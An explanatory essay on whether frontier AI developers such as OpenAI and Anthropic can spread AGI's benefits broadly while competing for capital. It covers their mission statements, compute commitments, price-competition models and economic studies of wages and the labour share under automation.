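# Can the benefits of AGI be shared broadly when its developers compete for capital and customers?

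## What developers promised and why they need so much capital

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. A handful of companies are openly trying to build it. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. People in the field call them frontier developers because they build the most capable AI models.

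All three companies say that their work should benefit humanity. They also build it with private money and compete with one another for customers, staff and computing power. Whether this is compatible with their stated aim depends partly on who receives the gains if AGI goes well, and partly on whether competition makes that outcome more or less likely. The two answers can differ, because a race could give everyone cheap AI and then end in disaster.

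### The promises

OpenAI made the earliest and most specific promises. It started as a nonprofit in December 2015, with the stated goal of advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

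OpenAI set out its principles more fully in its 2018 Charter, where it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also said its primary fiduciary duty (the duty to put someone else's interests first) was to humanity.

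The Charter's most unusual clause commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgment, since the Charter names no one else to decide which rivals count as value-aligned and leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". The commitment is still in force, at least on paper. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, lists it among those that survived the company's 2025 reorganisation.

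Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the company's filings and found that in 2021 it gave its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later filings have "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* uses essentially the same wording. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives that company's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

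Of these statements, only OpenAI's mention distribution. A technology can benefit humanity in total while most of the gain goes to a few people, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind should not be held to OpenAI's 2015 wording. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's filings for 2016 and 2017 still referred to safe AI and to benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The company's current mission is to ensure "that AGI benefits all of humanity", which mentions neither safety nor even distribution.

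### What "broadly" can mean

OpenAI's recent statements contain three ideas of broad distribution. The first is cheap access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI aims to get "truly general AI" to as many people as it can. The second is a share of the wealth, for which Altman thinks governments "may need to consider new economic models". The third is a say in how AI is used, with key decisions made through democratic processes and not only by AI labs.

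In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promised a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They were more guarded about wealth, saying that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates" rather than promising everyone a share.

People can gain in one of these three forms without gaining in the others. A translator might use an excellent free assistant, lose most of her income to the same software, and have no vote on either. Someone whose government owned stock in AI companies could collect a yearly dividend but have no influence over which models those companies release. So evidence about one form, such as falling prices, doesn't settle much about the other two.

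Avoiding catastrophe is a fourth benefit, and it differs from the others because everyone would share it. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Anthropic told prospective investors that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". If developers avoid such an outcome, even people who never use AI or own shares in an AI company gain, and nobody can buy a larger portion of the benefit. Economists call this a public good. Markets tend to undersupply public goods because whoever pays for one gets only a small part of the benefit. Safety also can't be provided after a catastrophe, whereas a government can tax and redistribute profits years after a company earns them.

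### Why the work needs so much money

The $1 billion of 2015 was far too little. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. To raise the money, it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published six years later, Altman wrote that making the company's services available to all of humanity "currently requires hundreds of billions of dollars and may eventually require trillions".

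In 2019 OpenAI wanted capital mainly for research, and said it was concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products. By 2025 it also needed capital to serve hundreds of millions of people, and was rationing use because it could not meet demand. Cheap access for everyone, the first kind of broad distribution, is therefore one reason these companies need so much capital.

Developers spend most of the money on computing capacity, or compute. To train a model, a developer runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and it has nothing new to sell until the run has finished and the model works. It then needs more chips to answer customers' requests. Chips and related equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The buildings and their power supply take years to arrange, and the developer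 must pay its researchers in the meantime.

Developers therefore have to guess how much capacity they will need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports his explanation that a company with too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one with too much may be unable to pay for it. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of its growth scenarios.

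OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13 billion in revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Altman says that buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird but serves universal prosperity by driving down the cost of AI.

### The sums involved

Anthropic's figures are firmer because in October 2026 it published an S-1, the prospectus that a company files with US regulators before listing its shares. By then it had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The share sale in November raised $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold stock (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies, including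 Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. In total, it has raised roughly $259 billion before fees.

Anthropic's commitments are several times larger. Early readers of the S-1 reached quite different totals, presumably because they included different contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted at least $542 billion, while Mowshowitz put the figure at roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes reported that an amendment Anthropic filed on November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing.

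About half of that total isn't due until 2031 to 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, which it could pay several times over from cash. Payments due by the end of 2030 add up to $451.6 billion. Its October cash plus the November proceeds (about $249 billion) would cover a little over half of that, and the rest has to come from customers or more investors. Anthropic also couldn't cancel much of this spending if demand disappoints. Tully examined seven of the larger contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that 70% by value are non-cancellable.

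OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so more of its figures come from leaks and analysts. The company itself announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). That deal valued it at $730 billion before the new money. In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Less than a week later CNBC put the sum at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

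For computing, the closest equivalent to Anthropic's commitments is the research firm Bernstein's estimate of OpenAI's deals. Yang (2026), in a Chinese-language report for DoNews, says Bernstein put the deals with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon at about $300 billion, $250 billion and $138 billion, mostly over five to eight years. If every contract that Bernstein identified runs to plan, OpenAI will spend $614 billion by 2030. OpenAI's own projection is higher. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July 2026 company presentation projected about $856 billion for computing and infrastructure through 2030, up from a target of around $600 billion in February. Part of that increase may come from a broader definition, and the $856 billion is a projection, not a contractual obligation. In the same presentation, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion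 more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, a shortfall it would need outside capital to cover.

### From mission to rivalry

To pursue its mission, a developer needs a frontier model, and building one takes capital. Investors expect returns on that capital, and those returns depend on beating rivals. If each of these steps holds, a company that set out to serve everyone ends up having to win a commercial race, though some of the steps are weaker than others.

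The claim that the mission needs a frontier model is a strategic judgment. OpenAI argued in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's founders similarly reasoned that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Both arguments are plausible, but universities, charities and government institutes do safety research without selling a frontier model. OpenAI itself said in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else succeed.

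Whether this capital brings pressure for returns depends partly on who provides it and on what terms. OpenAI's early investors accepted limits on their profit. Google DeepMind faces shareholders' expectations indirectly, through its parent company, Google, which has large profits of its own. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and a trust with no financial stake elects part of its board. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company.

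Some of Anthropic's backers have motives besides a return on their shares. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each invest in the company, sell it computing capacity, buy its models and compete with it, as Forlini describes. They can profit from Anthropic's growth even if their shares do badly, because Anthropic spends much of the money they invest on their computing capacity.

The developers mostly agree that the rivalry is real. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. In November 2026, Altman called the contest between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and "a bad thing", according to NPR. Eight years earlier, OpenAI had worried in its Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

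The companies reply that commercial success also helps their missions. OpenAI's nonprofit holds a large stake in the business, and Taylor (2025) argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that as the company succeeds, that stake will be worth more and can fund more philanthropy. Amodei has described Anthropic's approach as "a middle way", meant to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially.

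### Three economic terms and four positions

Much of the argument about who gains depends on the difference between consumer surplus, normal returns and rent. Suppose an AI assistant is worth $60 a month to a user, and the developer charges $20. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay, which here is $40. Now suppose that $12 would cover the developer's costs, including a normal return, which is the profit needed to keep investors' capital in the business. The other $8 is rent, or profit above that level, and it usually lasts only while something keeps rivals out. If a rival offers an equally good assistant for $12, the rent disappears and the user's surplus rises to $48.

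The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, with the rest going to owners of capital. In a country with an income of $100 and wages of $60, it is 60%. If AI raises national income to $150 and wages to $65, workers are better off, but the labour share falls to 43%. People can therefore disagree about whether this economy has shared the benefits, depending on whether they care more about living standards or about relative wealth and the power that comes with it.

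There are four main positions on whether developers can keep these promises while competing for capital and customers. Some people expect competition to spread the benefits, because rivals will keep cutting prices until most of the value reaches users. Others expect owners to keep the benefits, because the income will go to whoever holds the chips, models and shares, and cheap AI will do little for people whose work it replaces. A third group is concerned with whether AGI goes well at all, and thinks competition makes developers less careful because each fears that a delay will give a rival the lead. In contrast, Anthropic in particular argues that commercial success helps make AI safer, because it funds safety research and gives a careful company enough influence for others to copy its practices.

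## The case that competition will spread the benefits

Some people expect AGI's benefits to spread even if developers care only about profit, because competition will force prices down. On this view, the promises in the OpenAI Charter matter much less than how many companies could deliver what it promises.

### How price competition works

Suppose a business pays a person $10 to check a contract, and AI can do it for $1. That dollar is the marginal cost, the cost of checking one more contract, and it mostly covers chips and electricity. This example leaves out the cost of training the model for now.

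If only one company sells this AI, it can charge anything up to $10. It will usually charge less, because a lower price brings in customers who wouldn't otherwise have paid for the task. How much less depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. According to Lerner's rule, a standard result in economics, a single seller makes the most profit when

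(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

where P is the price, MC is the marginal cost and ε is the elasticity. If ε is 1.2, the best price is $6. Buyers save $4 per task and the seller makes $5.

Suppose a second company offers an equally good product and has the same costs. It can charge $5.90 and take most of the customers. The first company can respond with $5.80, and in the simplest model they keep undercutting each other until the price is $1. Buyers then save the full $9. If the second company's costs are $1.20 instead, the first can stop just below $1.20 and keep almost 20 cents per task. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) contains a similar result for a proposed marketplace in which AI providers compete for users' tasks. The cheapest qualified provider wins nearly all the work, and its average profit per query approaches the gap between its own cost and the second-lowest cost.

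Price wars don't go this far if no company has enough capacity to serve everyone. AI developers order computing capacity years ahead, so it may be more realistic to assume that each one chooses how much to supply and the price then adjusts until everything sells. Economists call this Cournot competition. With N identical sellers, the right-hand side of Lerner's rule becomes 1/(Nε), which gives these prices for the same task:

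| Sellers | Price | Buyer saves | Seller's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $1.71 | $8.29 | $0.71 |
| 3 | $1.38 | $8.62 | $0.38 |
| 4 | $1.26 | $8.74 | $0.26 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a second seller, so the argument holds even with few sellers. They must act independently, though, since four companies that coordinated their prices could go back to $6.

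The buyer in this example is a business, and households gain only if that business also faces competition. Graylin, a technology executive and investor, argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026) that competition will pass the gain on to consumers. If AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, he says, competition will push a $4 loaf towards $0.40, provided that wheat, energy and labour also get much cheaper, which he expects. As evidence that developers don't keep the gain, he cites a study he co-wrote of 51 business deployments. In deployments where AI agents called in a person only when necessary, the median productivity gain was 71%, and Graylin says it went to the companies using the AI. This is decent evidence that value passes from developers to their customers, but it doesn't show that those customers then cut their own prices.

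Competition among a developer's customers can also raise or lower the developer's profit. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) considers companies that buy access to an AI model, adapt it with their own data and compete with one another. In its analysis, fiercer competition on quality always raises the developer's profit, while fiercer competition on price sometimes raises it and sometimes lowers it by leading the companies to spend less on adapting the model.

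### What innovators kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known historical estimate in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He found that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers the cost of production, and the innovator keeps part of the saving as extra profit until rivals catch up. He estimated the size of that profit from data on the US nonfarm business sector between 1948 and 2001, rather than by following individual inventions. Innovators initially kept around 7% of the gain, and this profit shrank by about 20% a year. If an innovation saves society $100 a year, the innovator makes $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about 75 cents in the eleventh, while the $100 saving continues.

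This is a strong reason to doubt that inventing something valuable is enough to capture its value. But the estimate has some important limits for AGI:

- It is an average over a whole economy, which includes many small improvements that rivals could easily copy. A few innovators kept far more than 2%.
- It depends on how much profit counts as a normal return on capital. The extra profit is a small difference between large numbers, so a modest error there would change the result a lot.
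- The data end in 2001, before the rise of today's largest online platforms.
- It covers the split between producers and everyone else, and not the split among everyone else. A large company that buys AI counts as a user too.

A small share of a huge gain is still a lot of money. If AGI created $10 trillion of value a year and its developers kept 2%, they would make $200 billion a year. Investors could do well even while nearly all the value went to other people.

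### Why AGI could be unprofitable for its developers

Some people who expect AI to automate AI research think developers will end up with even less. Today one company's models are better than another's largely because its researchers have found better methods. Once AI can do this research, every leading developer can use its own AI to look for better methods, and they may all find ones that work about equally well. Since they also buy similar chips and train on similar data, their models would become close substitutes. The AI could also write the software that runs the models cheaply and build specialised versions for particular industries, which would remove two other ways to stand out. Price would then fall towards marginal cost, and developers would make little money from AGI itself, however valuable it was.

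It is hard to say how quickly this would happen. A company with more computing power could run more AI researchers, so its lead might grow for years before it shrank. Developers also have customer data that rivals lack, and Google designs its own AI chips. A developer with a long enough lead might decide not to sell its best model and instead use it to enter other industries, which would leave rivals no price to undercut.

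In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he expected AI to resemble cloud computing, where the cost and difficulty of entry leave room for three or perhaps four companies. He said their margins would be neither astronomical nor zero, and that AI models differ more than cloud services do. Patel replied that a developer can charge only for its model's advantage over the next best one, and that improvements in AI methods spread unusually fast. Developers would therefore need to keep making progress indefinitely to keep making money.

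Amodei disagreed, but accepted that margins could disappear if AI models learn to build AI models and this ability spreads through the economy. He thought this would commoditise the whole economy at once, not just AI. Amodei has an interest in the view that AI companies will be profitable, so this concession is more informative than his forecast.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could have a similar effect without any self-improvement. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to one without paying to train it, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Open models also limit what developers can charge for closed ones. If an open model does the contract check for $1, few customers will pay $6 for a closed model that does it only slightly better.

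Graylin thinks that Chinese developers are deliberately making AI a cheap commodity, and that most customers will settle for "good-enough intelligence". Competition has already driven much of the fall in AI prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) dates the change to May 2024, around the time of a price war involving the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Some business customers are considering cheaper models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching "existential and, frankly, escalating".

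Switching costs probably slow price competition more than they prevent it. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months but that switching costs last longer. Customers have built Anthropic's coding tool into their software testing and compliance systems, and an open model doesn't replace that work. Still, a business will put up with a lot of inconvenience if the alternative costs a fifth as much, and capable AI agents might do most of the switching themselves.

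### Who pays for training

The $1 in the contract example covers only the cost of running the model. If competition pushes the price to $1, developers never recover what they spent on training, and a company that foresees this won't train the model.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) includes this condition in its model of automation. A supplier trains a model only if

(price − running cost) × expected lifetime use ≥ training cost

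with future use discounted to its present value. Suppose training costs $10 billion. At the four-seller price of $1.26, a developer needs about 38 billion tasks to break even. At $6 it needs 2 billion, and at $1 no amount of use is enough.

Developers therefore need some market power, meaning the ability to charge more than marginal cost. Defenders of competition can accept this, because a margin that only covers training and a normal return isn't rent, and buyers who pay $1.26 for something that used to cost $10 still get nearly all of the gain. If margins fall too low, some companies will leave the market and prices will rise until the rest can cover their costs. Each company may need only a temporary lead, as long as it earns enough before rivals catch up.

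Amodei described the current situation roughly like this, using made-up numbers. A model that cost $1 billion to train last year might bring in $4 billion this year and cost $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. But the company also spends $10 billion this year training the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year. He expects the losses to end when spending on training levels off.

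The harder question is how many developers can cover the cost of training at the same time. Suppose that customers spend $200 billion a year with the four sellers from the table. Each seller makes about $10.4 billion before paying for training. If staying at the frontier costs each seller $10 billion a year, all four can survive, but a fifth could not. At $18 billion only three can survive, and at $50 billion only one can, which would put the price back up to $6. OpenAI spent $34 billion in total in 2025, so these costs are plausible. The case for competition is much weaker if training costs grow faster than sales.

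Cheaper training would make new open-weight models easier to fund. Graylin puts Chinese developers' training costs at a tenth of American developers', while *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a 63-fold gap and attributes it to more efficient model designs. Even so, someone has to pay to develop each new open-weight model, and the companies that host it for others have little reason to do so.

### Profit can move to a scarce input

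Low profits for AI developers don't guarantee large gains for users, because whoever owns something that every developer needs may collect the profit instead. Suppose there are only enough chips for a limited number of contract checks, and buyers would pay $4 for the last check. Developers bid against each other for chips until each check costs them $4 to run. Buyers then save $6 per check instead of $9, developers make nothing extra, and chip owners get the other $3.

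Athey and Scott Morton point to such bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), including Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips, exclusive data, and the operating systems and online platforms through which AI products reach customers. Energy and land could become bottlenecks too. Graylin, who expects consumers to win eventually, says that for now the money is going to shareholders, chip suppliers and infrastructure owners.

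The usual reply is that high profits attract competitors. If chips are expensive, more companies will design and make them, and the $3 will shrink. This argument seems right for chips and electricity over a decade or so, though factories and power plants take years to build. It is less convincing for land, which nobody can make more of, and for data that only one company has.

### How a developer that values welfare would set prices

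A developer could also choose to charge less than it can. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, worked out what a company should do if it cares about social welfare as well as profit. (Restrepo is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

In the model, one company has a monopoly on an AI that can do some kinds of work without human help. Financiers own the company, and other households live mainly on wages. Employers treat the AI's work and a person's as interchangeable, so the price of the AI is also the wage of anyone who still does that job. A price cut therefore helps buyers of the product but lowers the wages of workers who compete with the AI.

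The company's best price follows a modified version of Lerner's rule:

(P − MC) / P = M / ε, where M = 1 − μ + D + S

A company that cares only about profit has M = 1. μ is the weight a company puts on other people's welfare, and it pushes the price down towards marginal cost. At μ = 0.5, the company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy. D adjusts for who loses, and is positive if the AI competes mainly with poorer households and negative if it competes with richer ones. S reflects a wish to avoid disrupting anyone's wages and pushes the price up.

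Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 US occupations, assuming that AI could do each job at half the current cost and that workers leave an affected occupation at 4% a year. A pure profit-maximiser starts by charging 32% above marginal cost, rising to 50% in the long run as workers leave and the AI faces less competition from them. With μ = 0.5 and no other concerns, the markup is 15% at first and 20% later. The remaining workers' pay falls to the AI's initial price, which is about 66% of the old wage in the first case and 58% in the second.

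Concern for the poor changes these prices surprisingly little. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers, but on average they live in households at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no wages to lose. Concern about disruption changes the prices more. A company that values profit, welfare and stable wages would initially charge a 33% markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15% on AI that replaces high-paid ones, and both markups would move to 20% over time.

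Wider access does the most harm in the early years, when AI replaces low-paid workers who haven't yet found other jobs. It does the most good when AI makes things that people could not make before, since no worker loses, or when taxes and public support already spread the gains.

With N competing sellers, the 1 − μ term becomes (1 − μ)/N, while D and S stay the same. Prices are already close to marginal cost, so a well-meaning company can do little more to widen access, and protecting workers becomes its main reason to charge anything other than the market price. But it would struggle to do this alone, because customers could switch to a cheaper rival.

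It is also unclear whether expensive AI protects workers. Lehr and Restrepo find that a monopolist's high prices give workers modest protection at consumers' expense. Athey and Scott Morton describe conditions under which displaced workers lose twice, first when cheap AI lowers their wages and again when the supplier raises its price. Businesses that have fully automated a job may not rehire anyone when the price rises, so the workers pay more for goods without getting their jobs back. Athey and Scott Morton model AI as an import whose profits leave the country, but they think the model also approximates a country where only a few people receive the profits.

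Lehr and Restrepo advise pricing near marginal cost, but their model omits the training costs a company would need to recover. They also exclude existential risk, and their calculations consider one occupation at a time. A cashier replaced by AI can move to work that AI can't yet do, but AGI could, by definition, do most or all cognitive work, which would leave far fewer jobs to move to.

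## The case that owners will keep the benefits

Falling prices help people who have money to spend, and most people get their money by working. If AGI can do that work for less than a person costs, employers will have little reason to pay people for it. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that wages may then no longer reliably give people a claim on what the economy produces. The income would go to whoever owns the chips, models, robots and land, even if competition among developers made AI itself almost free.

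### When workers gain as a group

Total wage income is national income multiplied by the labour share. Suppose output grows by a factor of g while the labour share falls from s₀ to s₁. If income starts at Y, wages go from s₀Y to s₁gY, so workers as a group gain only if

g × s₁ > s₀

If AGI triples a country's income from 100 to 300 but the labour share falls from 60% to 10%, total wages halve from 60 to 30. For wages to stay at 60, the labour share would have to be at least 20% (60% / 3). With a labour share of 10%, the country's income would have to grow sixfold.

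These figures are already adjusted for inflation, so the tripling includes the effect of AI making goods cheaper. In this example, lower prices would protect workers only if their cost of living halved relative to prices in general. For a household that spends much of its income on rent, the relative cost of living could rise instead, since AI can't make more land in a crowded city.

The condition also shows that mediocre AI can be bad for workers. If output rises only from 100 to 110 and the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, wage income drops from 60 to 55. Carvalho (2025) notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson worry about this kind of "so-so automation", which displaces many people without making the economy much more productive.

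Many workers also own some capital, so they may do much better than they would on wages alone. In the tripling example, capital income rises from 40 to 270, or 6.75 times. A household that got just 8% of its income from capital would break even if its capital income grew as fast as the country's. That share is surprisingly small, but many people would still fall short because they own no capital or own assets whose income wouldn't keep pace.

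### Why the outcome depends on substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily businesses switch between workers and equipment when their relative cost changes. In an example from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), wages rise 10% relative to equipment costs and businesses respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is about 2. At that elasticity, if a country builds 20% more equipment per worker, wages rise by only 10% relative to equipment costs, so capital's share of income goes up. If the elasticity is below 1, relative wages rise by a larger percentage than equipment per worker, and labour's share goes up instead.

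In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use hammers to explain why capital hasn't taken a larger share of income. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so if owners keep making hammers, hammers lose value and hands become scarce. They think this is why capital's share in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, and they cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the US. A robot that can use a hammer would change this, because owners could then make more hands as well as more hammers.

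The effect of the elasticity, σ, is easiest to see with a standard production function. If capital per worker grows by a factor of k, and capital starts with 40% of income, output grows by a factor of

[0.4 × k^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.6]^(σ/(σ−1))

A tenfold increase in capital per worker gives these results, with income starting at 100 and wages at 60:

| Elasticity | Income | Labour share | Wage income |
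|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 156 | 94% | 146 |
| 1 | 251 | 60% | 151 |
| 2 | 348 | 32% | 112 |
| Perfect substitutes | 460 | 13% | 60 |

Wage income never falls below 60, even when the labour share collapses. Adding capital therefore doesn't by itself make workers poorer in absolute terms. Wages can halve only if the technology changes so that machines can do things that previously only people could do.

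### What models of automation imply for wages

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider the limiting case in which a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. As in Lehr and Restrepo's model, the price of the machine's work then limits what employers will pay a person. Each new machine raises output but also adds to the supply of labour, which moves income from workers to the owners of traditional capital. In the long run people can build as many machines as they like, so labour is no longer scarce. Growth then depends on something that nobody can reproduce, such as land, and its owners receive all the gains.

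Until machines can do all the work, wages depend partly on how fast automation proceeds. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh, compares the pace of automation with the pace of capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work left for people, and wages may rise forever. If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that wages will collapse soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that AGI would eventually make them collapse, because delay would mainly give people time to save, retrain or change the law.

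Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, show that wages can fall even with partial automation and perfectly competitive markets. In their model, households build up wealth but sometimes lose it, for example when heirs spend an inheritance. They therefore supply more capital only if it earns a higher return. Automation increases the demand for capital, so the return rises permanently, and owners and workers divide the productivity gain:

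productivity gain = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the cost of capital

If capital's share of income is 34.5%, a 10% rise in the cost of capital takes up about 3.5 percentage points of any productivity gain. If automation raises productivity by only 2.5%, owners receive more than the whole gain, and average wages must fall by roughly 1%.

A 10% rise takes the cost of capital only from around 11.5% a year to 12.6%. When Moll and colleagues applied the model to US automation between 1980 and 2014, output rose by 11% and the labour share fell from 65.5% to 57%. Workers as a group lost, because their total income fell from 65.5% of the original output to about 63% (1.11 × 57%). Average wages were 3% lower in 2020 and 1% lower in the long run.

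This result depends heavily on how people save. If savers would supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, the cost of capital couldn't rise for long, and workers would eventually get the entire productivity gain. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, which fits their model, but factors other than automation could also have raised it. They also studied a fairly small productivity gain, and AGI might bring a much larger one.

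Restrepo later reached a more hopeful conclusion about AGI itself. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Labour's share of income then falls to zero, but total wages stay above their level before AGI. To prove the result about wages, he considers a small group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce things the old way. In a competitive economy nobody can raise total output by rearranging who does what, so these workers must already contribute at least as much in the AGI economy as they would in the zone. Their wages must therefore be at least as high as before AGI.

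If that is right, wage income couldn't halve as it does in the tripling example. But the proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. The people in the zone would also need land and energy, and they would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that even if it didn't, the total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. A tenant, however, would pay the higher rent instead of receiving it. Restrepo also starts from an economy with no computing power, in which workers earn all the income, whereas today's workers share income with the owners of machines and buildings.

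### Work that people might keep

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. AI eventually does all of it, sometimes alongside people. Supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and live performance, can stay the same size while everything else grows. Companies may leave some supplementary work to people because they have better uses for their computing power.

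These jobs would still pay, but their wages wouldn't keep rising. If the computing power needed to replace a waiter costs $15 an hour, a restaurant won't pay a waiter more than that for long. Restrepo expects this limit to apply even to therapists and doctors, because enough computing power could make up for any missing human touch.

That argument seems less convincing for work that customers value because a person does it, such as performing in a concert or playing in a football match. A recording of a pianist is already almost free, and people still buy tickets. Trammell and Patel accept that if people remain essential for some important goods, demand for their labour would soar and the labour share could even rise. In the tripling example, people would only need to spend 20% of their income on human work, as long as that money went to the workers. Nobody knows whether they would, since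 hardly anyone has had to choose between a person and a machine that is better at everything else.

The speed of the change could also differ between jobs. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects employers to automate gradually, with total wages rising throughout. He cites estimates that the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those estimates, the computers match at most 100,000 brains, although AI may need far less computing power than a brain for many jobs. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough could suddenly cut the pay of everyone with a particular skill, while people whose work AI can't yet do would earn a large premium.

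### Capital and inequality under full automation

Trammell and Patel are more concerned with who owns capital than with wages. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra capital pushed returns down and wages up, but that this effect disappears once machines can fully replace workers, and capital's share of income then approaches 100%.

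Income inequality would then come to resemble wealth inequality, which is much greater. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest Gini coefficient on record for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

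About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold around half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that a modest house in Kansas City would gain much value, because it doesn't help anyone build robots or train AI. Many people would therefore miss out on the 6.75-fold rise in capital income.

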